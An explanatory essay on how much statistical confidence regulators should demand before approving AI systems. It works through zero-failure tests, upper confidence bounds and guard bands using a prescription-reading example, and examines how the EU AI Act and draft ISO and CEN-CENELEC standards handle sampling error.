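# The statistical confidence regulators should demand before approving AI systems

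## What it means to approve a system at a stated confidence

Many legal systems require someone to show that a risky product is safe enough before it goes on sale. The usual procedure is conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements and records the result. Medical devices and lifts go through it, and the European Union's AI Act extends it to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those for hiring or law enforcement.

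AI systems built by machine learning fit this procedure badly. Engineers can calculate the load a lift cable will bear, but not what a model with millions or billions of learned parameters will do with its next input. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the only way to learn how often such a system fails is to test it on randomly drawn cases and count the failures. A count from a sample always leaves some doubt. For example, a system that fails on average once in every 50 uses has about a 13% chance of passing 100 test cases without a failure.

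Someone must therefore decide how much of this evidence is enough, and the law so far offers little guidance. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found no number for acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the Council of Europe's AI convention. Regulators could fill the gap with a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure whose error rates they fix in advance. People disagree about whether regulators should do this and which rates they should choose, and the dispute depends on a small amount of statistics that one example can explain.

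### How safe and how sure

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that reads handwritten prescriptions and enters the dose into a pharmacy's computer. A wrongly entered dose counts as a failure, and the regulator allows the program to fail on at most 1% of uses. This limit is the acceptance threshold.

The program also has a true failure rate, which is the share of all the prescriptions it would ever handle in its intended use for which it would get the dose wrong. Nobody can observe that rate directly. The regulator sees only test results, and a bad program can do well on a test by luck. So the regulator also needs to set a confidence level, which is how sure it must be that the program meets the threshold. At 95% confidence, a program that fails on 1% of uses or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

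The confidence level and the failure rate are independent, though people often confuse them and read "approved at 95% confidence" as a statement about how well the system works. A regulator could demand 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one use in ten, and 44 test cases without a failure would be enough. The same regulator could ask for only 60% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one use in a thousand, and would need 916 test cases without a failure. The first system would be approved at the higher confidence level but may fail a hundred times as often. Nor is 95% the probability that an approved system is safe. That probability also depends on what the regulator knew about the system beforehand, as *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) shows for factory inspection.

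Levy and Perl propose a similar separation for AI regulation. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, which they treat as a value judgement with consequences for civil liability. The next step is to compute a statistical upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with that probability. Choosing the confidence level is as much a value judgement as choosing the acceptable failure probability. JCGM (2012), the guide to conformity assessment from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, distinguishes the limit on the true value of a property from the limit on its measured value, and treats both as business or policy decisions.

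### A test that allows no failures

A hypothesis test checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. For an approval decision, the natural starting assumption is that the program is unacceptable, meaning that it fails on 1% of uses or more. (Counting a program at exactly 1% as unacceptable is a convention with no practical effect.) The regulator approves the program only if its test results would be very unlikely under that assumption, so inconclusive results count against the applicant.

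The false approval rate is the probability that the test passes a program whose failure rate is at or above the threshold. Textbooks also call it the type I error rate, alpha or the consumer's risk. The false rejection rate (the type II error rate, beta or the producer's risk) is the probability that the test fails an acceptable program. Power is the probability that the test passes a program with a stated, acceptable failure rate, so it equals one minus the false rejection rate.

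The meanings of "type I error" and "type II error" depend on the starting assumption. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page on inspecting batches of goods, starts from the assumption that the product is good, so a type I error means rejecting a good batch and a type II error means accepting a bad one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with AI testing, uses the same convention. A rule that specifies only a "type I error of 5%" can therefore protect the public or the manufacturer, depending on whether its writer started by assuming the system is bad or good.

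The simplest version of the test allows no failures at all. How many cases does it need? A program that fails on exactly 1% of uses handles any one randomly drawn prescription correctly with probability 0.99. If the draws are independent, it handles $n$ of them correctly with probability $0.99^n$. The regulator wants this probability to be no more than the permitted false approval rate $\alpha$, which gives

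$$n \geq \frac{\ln(\alpha)}{\ln(1 - \text{threshold})}$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 prescriptions. For 99% confidence it is 458.2, so the test needs 459. These numbers also suffice for programs that fail on more than 1% of uses, because such programs pass even less often. One that fails on 2% of uses completes 299 cases without a failure about once in 400 attempts.

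The formula also shows that, if testing alone has to prove a system safe, lowering the failure threshold can add far more test cases than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the false approval rate to a fifth and requires about 50% more cases. Tightening the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, at the same 95% confidence, multiplies the number of cases by ten, to nearly 3,000. For very small failure rates, the number soon becomes unworkable.

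At a 1% threshold, testing enough cases is feasible in ordinary practice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares eight sets of prompts that researchers use to check whether language models produce harmful output, and seven are large enough to meet the 299-case standard. But the calculation also assumes that each case is an independent random draw from the application domain, meaning the population of situations the system is meant for. Three hundred neatly written prescriptions from one clinic would be enough cases but would show very little about pharmacies in general.

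### What the test costs a good applicant

A program that fails on 0.5% of uses, half of what the regulator permits, deserves approval, but its chance of getting through 299 prescriptions without a failure is only $0.995^{299}$, or about 22%. Under the 459-case test the chance drops to 10%. An applicant who wants an 80% chance of passing the 299-case test needs a program that fails on no more than about one use in 1,340, or 0.075%, which is about one-thirteenth of the 1% the law permits.

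Rejecting a good program also harms patients if the pharmacist who would have used it makes more mistakes without it.

The remedy is to test more cases and allow a few failures. Factory inspectors have long worked this way. Their standard plan sets a sample size and the maximum number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. They judge a plan by its operating characteristic curve, which shows the probability of passing at each true defect rate. A good plan's curve stays high at low defect rates and falls steeply before the defect rate reaches the limit. If the plan allows no failures, the curve starts to fall as soon as the defect rate rises above zero.

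To choose the sample size, the regulator or the applicant must name a failure rate at which a program ought to have a good chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* works with a system whose expected failure rate is half the limit, which in the pharmacy example means 0.5%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* then gives a formula for a one-sided test:

$$N \geq \frac{(a\,s_0 + b\,s_1)^2}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

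$p_0$ is the threshold and $p_1$ is the failure rate of the good program. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at the matching rate, $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The multipliers $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. $a$ is 1.645 for a false approval rate of 5%, and $b$ is 0.842 for a power of 80%. With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $p_1 = 0.005$, the formula gives about 1,990 cases.

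The formula approximates the exact distribution of the failure count with a bell curve, and NIST suggests using at least 500 cases for this approximation when the threshold is 1%. An exact calculation for 2,000 cases gives a result close to the formula's. If the regulator allows up to 12 failures, a program that fails exactly 1% of the time passes 3.8% of the time, and one that fails 0.5% of the time passes 79% of the time. Allowing 13 failures would raise the false approval rate to about 6.5%, above the 5% limit. Because failures come in whole numbers, an exact test's false approval rate can rarely match the limit exactly and usually falls below it.

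Requiring no failures in 299 cases protects the public about as well as allowing twelve in 2,000, since both keep the false approval rate below 5%. The additional 1,700 cases increase the test's power, which mainly benefits the applicant. A regulator could therefore fix the threshold and the false approval rate and leave the sample size to the company, which knows better than anyone how good its program is likely to be. A company that expects a failure rate of 0.75% would need almost 9,000 cases for the same 80% chance of passing, and might decide to improve the program first.

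Testers can also use fewer cases by checking results as they come in. In a sequential plan, they decide after each case whether to accept the system, reject it or continue testing, using stopping rules set beforehand to control both error rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, describes a sequential method for comparing robot controllers that needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same statistical power.

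Regulators still have to choose the error rates. In NIST's account of batch inspection, typical values for either risk range from 1% to 20%. Göb and colleagues give 5% or 10% as the usual limits in the international sampling standards. These conventions come from trades where a bad batch mostly means returned goods, and they have no special authority for a program that doses patients.

### The upper confidence bound

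A regulator can apply the same rule without working out a permitted number of failures for every possible sample size. After the test, it can calculate how high the program's true failure rate could be before a result this good became implausible. Suppose the program failed on 12 of 2,000 prescriptions, a measured rate of 0.6%. A program with a true rate of 0.7% could easily produce 12 failures or fewer, and one with a true rate of 0.9% could do so with some luck. As the supposed true rate rises, the probability of seeing so few failures falls, reaching 5% at a true rate of about 0.97%. That rate is the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result.

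In symbols, after $k$ failures in $n$ cases the bound is the value $p_U$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i} (1 - p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The left-hand side is the binomial probability of $k$ failures or fewer. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson bound, introduced in 1934, and any statistical package will compute it.

The regulator then approves the system if the upper bound is at or below the threshold. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes this rule for AI systems in use and shows that it caps the false approval rate at alpha. Under the paper's scheme, with a 5% threshold, 97.5% confidence and 400 cases, a system may fail at most 11 times, a measured rate of 2.75%. In the pharmacy example, the program passes with 12 failures in 2,000, which give a bound just under 1%, but not with 13, which give about 1.03%.

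When the test finds no failures, the solution to the equation is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This "rule of three" is a quick check on any claim of a perfect record. *Physical AI* reports that in small robot trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 attempts without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. For a language model that produced nothing harmful in 520 prompts, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* puts the upper bound at 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174.

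Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson method exact. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that this means the method covers the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that rate is. Approximate methods reach the stated level on average but fall below it for some true rates. The exact method often covers the true rate more often than it has to, so it requires somewhat more evidence. For two-sided intervals, which bound the rate from below and above, Thulin found that the exact interval is longer by about $1/n$ on average than three widely recommended approximations. At 2,000 cases that is 0.05 of a percentage point, which seems a small increase for a guarantee that holds for every applicant. Some regulatory authorities already insist on exact intervals because of this guarantee.

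### Comparing the bare rate with the limit

Approving a system whenever its measured failure rate is below 1% is a much weaker rule than it looks, although anyone can follow it and it needs no confidence level.

A program with a true failure rate of exactly 1% will fail 20 times on average in a test of 2,000 prescriptions. If the regulator passes every program with a measured rate of 1% or lower, this one has a 56% chance of passing. In smaller tests, that chance varies sharply with the number of cases because each failure has a larger effect on the measured rate. It is 42% with 299 cases and 65% with 300. The table compares this shortcut with the two proper tests. Each entry is the probability that a program with the given true failure rate passes.

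| True failure rate | 299 cases, no failures allowed | 2,000 cases, up to 12 failures | 2,000 cases, measured rate of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 79% | over 99% |
| 0.75% | 11% | 27% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 56% |
| 1.2% | 3% | 0.5% | 24% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The standard in the last column readily approves good programs, which explains much of its appeal, and it also rejects very bad ones. Its weakness is with programs just over the limit. One that exceeds it by a fifth is still approved about one time in four.

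When a system's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, more data will not settle whether to approve it. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved the equivalent result for a score that manufacturers use to approve suppliers, which measures how comfortably a production process stays within its tolerances. When the true score equals the required score, the probability of acceptance approaches one half as the sample grows. A larger sample does narrow the zone around the limit in which decisions are close to a coin toss, but quadrupling the data only halves the zone's width. The same reasoning applies to failure counts, because in a large sample the measured rate is about as likely to land above the true rate as below it.

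Testing laboratories widely use this shortcut, which they call "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) makes it the default for the company's test reports unless a standard or the customer requires something else, and states that the reports then take no account of measurement uncertainty. But *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, says that simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. JCGM accepts the rule where the uncertainty is small compared with the permitted range, but warns that when a reading is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, whether the item is accepted or rejected. A good micrometer can meet JCGM's condition, but a test of 300 prescriptions does not, because the typical sampling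 error at a 1% failure rate is nearly 0.6 of a percentage point, more than half the limit.

Metrology's remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which an item passes. The 2,000-case test has one because it permits a true rate of up to 1% but passes only programs that measure 0.6% or lower. A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In JCGM's example of a police radar on a road with a 100 km/h limit, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the radar measures about 107 km/h or more. The guard band gives the benefit of the doubt to the motorist in this example and to the patient in the pharmacy example, while simple acceptance favors neither side.

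A tester can also decline to give a verdict. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, adds "inconclusive" to pass and fail. An agent that completes 45 of 50 runs has a measured success rate of 90%, above a requirement of 85%. But the 95% interval runs from 78.9% to 95.8%, and because it extends below 85%, the result is inconclusive. A developer or regulator can then call for more runs, but the regulator must also decide whether the product can be on the market while they continue.

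### Four positions on approval

Experts disagree about whether approval should depend on a test of this kind. Nessler and colleagues want the mandatory core of every conformity assessment to be a statistically valid test on random samples, measured against minimum requirements from a risk analysis. Decision theorists reply that no single confidence level can suit both a spam filter and a surgical robot, and that the level should depend on the consequences of each kind of error and on what is already known about the system. Advocates of safety cases want the developer to present a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with test results as only part of the evidence. A stronger, legal objection is that a statistic alone cannot amount to proof, however high the confidence.

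## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards now require

The EU AI Act requires a company to test a high-risk system before selling it, using a threshold set in advance, as in a hypothesis test. But the company chooses the threshold, and the Act doesn't specify how many cases to test or how sure the company must be of the result. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details, but their separate project on accuracy began only in August 2026.

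### How a high-risk system reaches the market

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers sensitive uses of AI, including biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts. Annex I covers products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system falls under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and those laws already require an outside safety check of the product.

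For most of the uses in Annex III, companies assess their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act (European Commission online edition), the maker of a hiring tool, which the Act calls the "provider", checks the tool against the Act's requirements with no outside body involved. This procedure is called internal control. The Commission can later introduce outside assessment for these systems, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

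The rule is stricter for biometric systems. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the system. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead. No harmonised standards for accuracy and robustness exist yet, so a provider of biometric systems could not rely on internal control today.

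Products under Annex I go through the conformity assessment their own safety law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the check only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed machinery from this route. Factory robots are now grouped with aircraft and cars, to which the Act's testing rules do not apply directly.

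On either route, the provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Under Annex IV, it must include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under the 2026 amendments, smaller companies may give this information on a simplified form, and notified bodies must accept the form. A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

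Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards, but a system that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. A provider that does not follow the standards has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation.

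The presumption makes a standard's statistical requirements very important. If a harmonised standard required 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold, most providers would probably aim for that figure. If it required only a measured failure rate below the threshold, an authority that suspected that a system had passed by luck would have to prove it, probably by running a larger test of its own.

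General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act and do not need a conformity assessment before sale. Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission has endorsed, but unlike a harmonised standard, it brings no presumption of conformity. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model still has to meet the rules for high-risk systems. In many such cases, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company and is responsible for any outside assessment the system needs, which a notified body carries out.

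### Thresholds that providers set for themselves

The Act's main rule on testing is in Article 9, on risk management. Paragraph 8 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". A metric is whatever the provider measures, such as the share of prescriptions that a program enters wrongly. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The most natural reading is an acceptance threshold, meaning a limit on the probability of failure. The phrase could also cover a confidence level, as in "95% sure that the program fails on fewer than 1% of uses", but the article does not require providers to read it that way.

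The words "prior defined" prevent a provider from running the test first and then setting the limit just above the result, but they don't specify what the limit should be. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without naming anyone other than the provider to make this judgement. Under internal control, the company that wants to sell the system therefore sets the limit, runs the test and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

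Suppose two companies make prescription readers like the one in the pharmacy example, and both programs count as high-risk. Before testing, each company sets a maximum failure rate of 1%. Company A tests 100 prescriptions and finds no failures. Company B tests 2,000 and finds 12, a rate of 0.6%. Both measured rates are below the threshold, and A's is lower. But at 95% confidence, A's true failure rate could be as high as 3%, while B's upper confidence bound is just under 1%. Only B has shown that its program meets the limit, and Article 9 has no express rule for distinguishing these results.

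Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figures either, but requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, connects this task to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments. Metrologists already use guard bands, so a benchmark that follows their practice could well include an allowance for sampling error.

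Researchers have treated the meaning of "appropriate level" as unsettled. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, devotes a section to working towards an "operationalisable benchmark for appropriate accuracy". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to contribute to harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and the measurement methods envisaged in Article 15. Any of these three could introduce a rule on confidence without a change in the law.

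Article 15 also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This helps hospitals and employers compare products, but a bare percentage can mislead. A provider can declare 99% accuracy after finding one error in 100 cases or 100 errors in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 4.7% in the first case but only about 1.2% in the second. Buyers could see this difference if the instructions also gave the number of test cases or the upper confidence bound, but Article 15 doesn't require providers to include either one.

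The Act is more demanding about where test cases come from. Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. To the extent that the system's purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. A test on prescriptions from a single clinic would be hard to defend if the program were meant for pharmacies across Europe.

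Representative data are not necessarily a random sample, though. A provider could assemble a set with the right proportions of hospitals, doctors and handwriting styles by picking suitable examples, and might leave out the hardest ones without meaning to. The formulas for the upper confidence bound assume random draws, which Article 10 does not mention. It does require "appropriate statistical properties" and an assessment of the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the data sets needed. The word "quantity" is the closest these provisions come to a sample size. A notified body could use it to reject a test of 50 cases, but would have to work out for itself how many cases were enough.

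Sample size matters even more for results on particular groups. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must give the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people the provider intends it to be used on. A provider might test a hiring tool on 2,000 applications, 60 of them from people with disabilities. If the tool makes no mistakes on those 60, the provider can report 100% accuracy for the group, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 4.9%. Showing a failure rate below 1% for the group at the same confidence would take 299 applications from its members without a failure.

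Providers may not know which group each test case comes from, because EU data protection law restricts the use of data about characteristics such as health and ethnic origin. The amended Act lets them process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. This makes it easier to measure accuracy by group, but providers still decide how many cases to collect.

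Annex IV also requires a description of why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. A provider could explain its sample size and confidence level there, and a notified body could ask about them, but the annex doesn't oblige either to do so.

### How a draft international standard handles sampling error

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. A system is robust if it keeps up its performance when conditions change. One example in the draft is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, which might have to cope with background noise or an Austrian speaker.

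The draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment is not a harmonised standard, so following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity. It could still influence European rules. According to the Commission, European standards writers prefer to build on international standards where these fit the Act. But the Commission requested a new European standard for quality management because the existing international one had different goals.

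The draft's procedure starts sensibly. A company describes the system's domain of use and lists the disturbances the system should withstand. It sets a threshold before the assessment and justifies it in writing. It then collects representative data and runs the tests. For instance, to check a text classifier against typing errors, a tester can randomly swap neighbouring letters and count how often the output changes.

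Under the draft's decision rule, the company must consider the system robust in the respect tested "if the measured failure rate is lower than that threshold". This is simple acceptance, which UKAS does not consider a valid decision rule on its own. The draft requires no minimum sample size, confidence level or other allowance for sampling error.

With a failure-rate threshold of 1%, a company could choose to test only ten cases. Its system would then have to handle all ten without failing to measure below the threshold. A system that fails on one use in ten, which is ten times the limit, would pass that test 35% of the time.

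The draft's data requirements offer some protection against such a test. Test sets should be complete and representative, and the tests must cover the domain of use as far as possible, which ten cases could hardly do for a complicated domain. The draft comes closest to specifying a sample size for systems that control an agent over a series of steps, where it recommends "a sufficient number of sequences" but gives no number.

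The draft mentions confidence intervals in an example about bootstrap resampling, in which developers retrain a model many times on randomly redrawn versions of its training data. The spread of the results indicates how much the model's performance depends on the data it learned from. To decide on approval, regulators instead need to know how far the finished model's failure rate could be from the rate in the test.

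Hypothesis testing also appears in an example about a simulation method that searches for rare failures. The method treats a network as locally robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. The rule that follows again compares a probability with a preset limit and does not set a false approval rate.

Two of the methods in the draft estimate robustness from the geometry of a network's data or outputs. These methods cannot support a verdict, and the draft recommends them only for comparing one model with another. It includes no similar caution about the simple failure count, although a count from a small sample can be just as unreliable.

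The rule can also work against the applicant. The draft allows a company to divide its test data by condition, such as weather or lighting, and requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold. If a company divides 1,000 cases equally among ten conditions, with a limit of 1% for each, one failure in any group of 100 gives a measured rate of exactly 1%, which is not below the limit. The system must therefore get through all 1,000 cases without a failure, and a system that fails on 0.1% of uses would do so about 37% of the time. If the company kept the 1,000 cases together, the same system could fail up to nine times and still pass, so it would almost certainly be successful.

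The false approval and false rejection rates therefore depend on how many cases the company tests and how it divides them. The company must justify the division and avoid skewing the evaluation, but it need not calculate either error rate. If it has not set the threshold when it plans the system, it may do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It can then learn roughly how well the system performs before choosing the threshold, and still comply with the rule that the threshold must be set before the assessment.

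The draft could fix its main problem with a small change that requires the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, instead of the measured rate, to be below the threshold, and requires the company to state its confidence level. Companies could keep the same tests and data, though many would need to add test cases to pass. ISO lists the draft as still under development, with voting closed.

### Late standards and later deadlines

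The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks that it reflects the law and then cites it in the Official Journal. AI systems that meet a cited standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The table shows the status of the standards most relevant to testing.

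| Standard | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as the first in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records the standard's adoption on 12 July and its citation on 14 October 2026. The standard gained legal effect in October, and some accounts date it to then. It covers how a provider organises its work, which the Act regulates in Article 17. A company can have excellent procedures for planning tests and filing reports and still approve its product after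 testing it on 50 cases.

The risk management standard deals more directly with thresholds, because Article 9 makes both thresholds and the judgement of acceptable risk part of risk management. CEN-CENELEC's draft of that standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment.

Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* series originally covered both accuracy and robustness, but each subject now has its own part. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the new projects as part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness. It still lists part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary describes a standard on transparency, so anyone who buys the draft for its title will get the wrong subject. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed initiative that supports standards experts, already lists part 2 as "Transparency".

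These delays helped push back the law itself. The recitals of the July amendments, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite the late standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Sources give different dates for the regulation because it went through several steps. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

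The requirements for high-risk systems will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before the new dates are largely exempt. For example, a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 does not have to meet the testing rules unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were on the market earlier.

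The drafters therefore still have time to decide what the accuracy standard should require. StandICT.eu describes the standard's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in every sector. Because it has to cover both hiring tools and medical devices, it is unlikely to set one maximum failure rate. But it could require every provider to draw test cases at random, state a confidence level and compare the upper confidence bound on the failure rate with the threshold. Nessler and colleagues would welcome a compulsory test, while advocates of safety cases would let providers choose their evidence.

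## Approval should rest on a test with fixed error rates

Supporters of a compulsory test argue that nobody can predict from a learned model's design how often it will fail. Even a small change in the starting values of the training can produce a very different model. Nessler and colleagues imagine a knife that its makers train on apples, broccoli and watermelons. It squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly stops working outside the kitchen. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a European household, but couldn't learn that from records of its training.

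In their 2023 position paper, they objected that a draft of the EU AI Act required a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important, but secondary to a statistical test. They have a commercial interest, since Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company that was already selling audits of this kind.

Fixing the error rates in advance also means that two applicants with the same results get the same decision, whoever assesses them. Levy and Perl add that a developer can calculate the sample size it needs before it starts testing, and that outsiders can repeat the test and challenge the result.

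### Three elements of a valid test

Nessler and colleagues say an assessor needs a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a test of whether the system meets those requirements on fresh random samples.

The definition has to explain how to collect one random case at a time, clearly enough that engineers outside the company would interpret it the same way. For the prescription reader, it would name the countries, the kinds of pharmacy and the scanners. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* shows why this matters with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A careful tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while an equally careful one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither has measured the accuracy in Germany, which is 90.7% because the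 actual ratio there is about four cats to three dogs.

Supporters disagree about how formal the definition should be. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, accept a description in words and interpret it as an average informed user would. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* instead proposes a probability model that lists the objects and conditions a system may meet and how often each occurs. A computer draws the test cases from this model, which makes the sampling repeatable. But if the model understates how often fog occurs, the tests will include too little fog, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

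The minimum performance requirements come from the risk analysis. In conventional risk management, engineers usually take the likelihood of a fault as given. The developers of a learned model can reduce that likelihood, so the analysis should give them a target failure rate. Suppose pharmacists catch 99 of every 100 wrong doses the program enters, and the regulator accepts at most ten uncaught errors per 100,000 prescriptions. The program may then enter up to 1,000 wrong doses per 100,000 prescriptions, a failure rate of 1%.

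The test cases must be independent of everything that went into the model, including what its engineers know. This is easy to get wrong. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients between training and validation. Many patients had images in both sets, so the model could do well by recognising patients. Its performance fell when the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set.

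### Why fixed test sets and training data rules fall short

If a public authority published one balanced test set for each kind of product and used it to decide approval, nobody could rule out that some of its contents had influenced a product's training. This can happen without any intention to cheat, for instance when an engineer remembers which cases an earlier version failed. A published set could save applicants a lot of work, but Nessler and colleagues think the idea comes from a misunderstanding of research benchmarks. Researchers use a fixed set of problems to compare training methods, and don't need the score to predict how one particular product will perform in use.

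Their alternative is expensive because each new model needs fresh cases, and someone has to establish the right answer for each. They consider this unavoidable for many applications. They would allow some synthetic cases, or extra cases from dangerous situations, if the developer can justify the change mathematically and adjusts the performance measures to match.

They also reject the idea that representative training data can guarantee a fair or accurate model. Training examples don't all have the same influence on the result, even if the algorithm gives them equal weight. Developers may have good reasons to use unrepresentative data. A company whose program struggles with one rare style of handwriting might add thousands of examples of it. A rule that training data must match the proportions found in pharmacies would forbid this, even though the added examples could make the program safer.

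This is a good argument against treating balanced training data as proof of quality. It is a weaker argument against all rules on training data, because such rules could still help developers find gaps before the final test.

### How a certification company applies the idea

TÜV AUSTRIA now uses the three elements in its audits, though its scheme is not an accredited procedure under the AI Act. The auditors start by assuming that the system is not good enough. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system must be right in more than 90% of cases and is right in 94% of the test cases. With 100 test cases it fails, because a system that is right exactly 90% of the time would score 94% or higher in 11.7% of such tests, which is above the 5% limit. With 200 test cases that probability falls to 3.2%, and the system passes.

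The scheme typically uses a false approval rate of 5%, which can be lower for critical requirements. Schweighofer and colleagues would base that choice on the remaining risk "that the developers of the AI system are willing to bear". This is an odd basis for a public safety rule, because users and bystanders bear most of the risk of a false approval.

The white paper also recommends dividing the 5% false approval rate among the tests when a system has several requirements to meet. Without this correction, a system that falls just short of ten requirements has a 40% chance of passing at least one test by luck, if the tests are independent. But a regulator that approves only systems that pass all ten tests does not need the correction, because a system that falls short of any requirement would have to pass that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. With a 1% failure limit and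 no failures allowed, the correction would needlessly raise the number of cases for each requirement from 299 to 528. The correction does make sense if the certificate lists each result as a separate claim.

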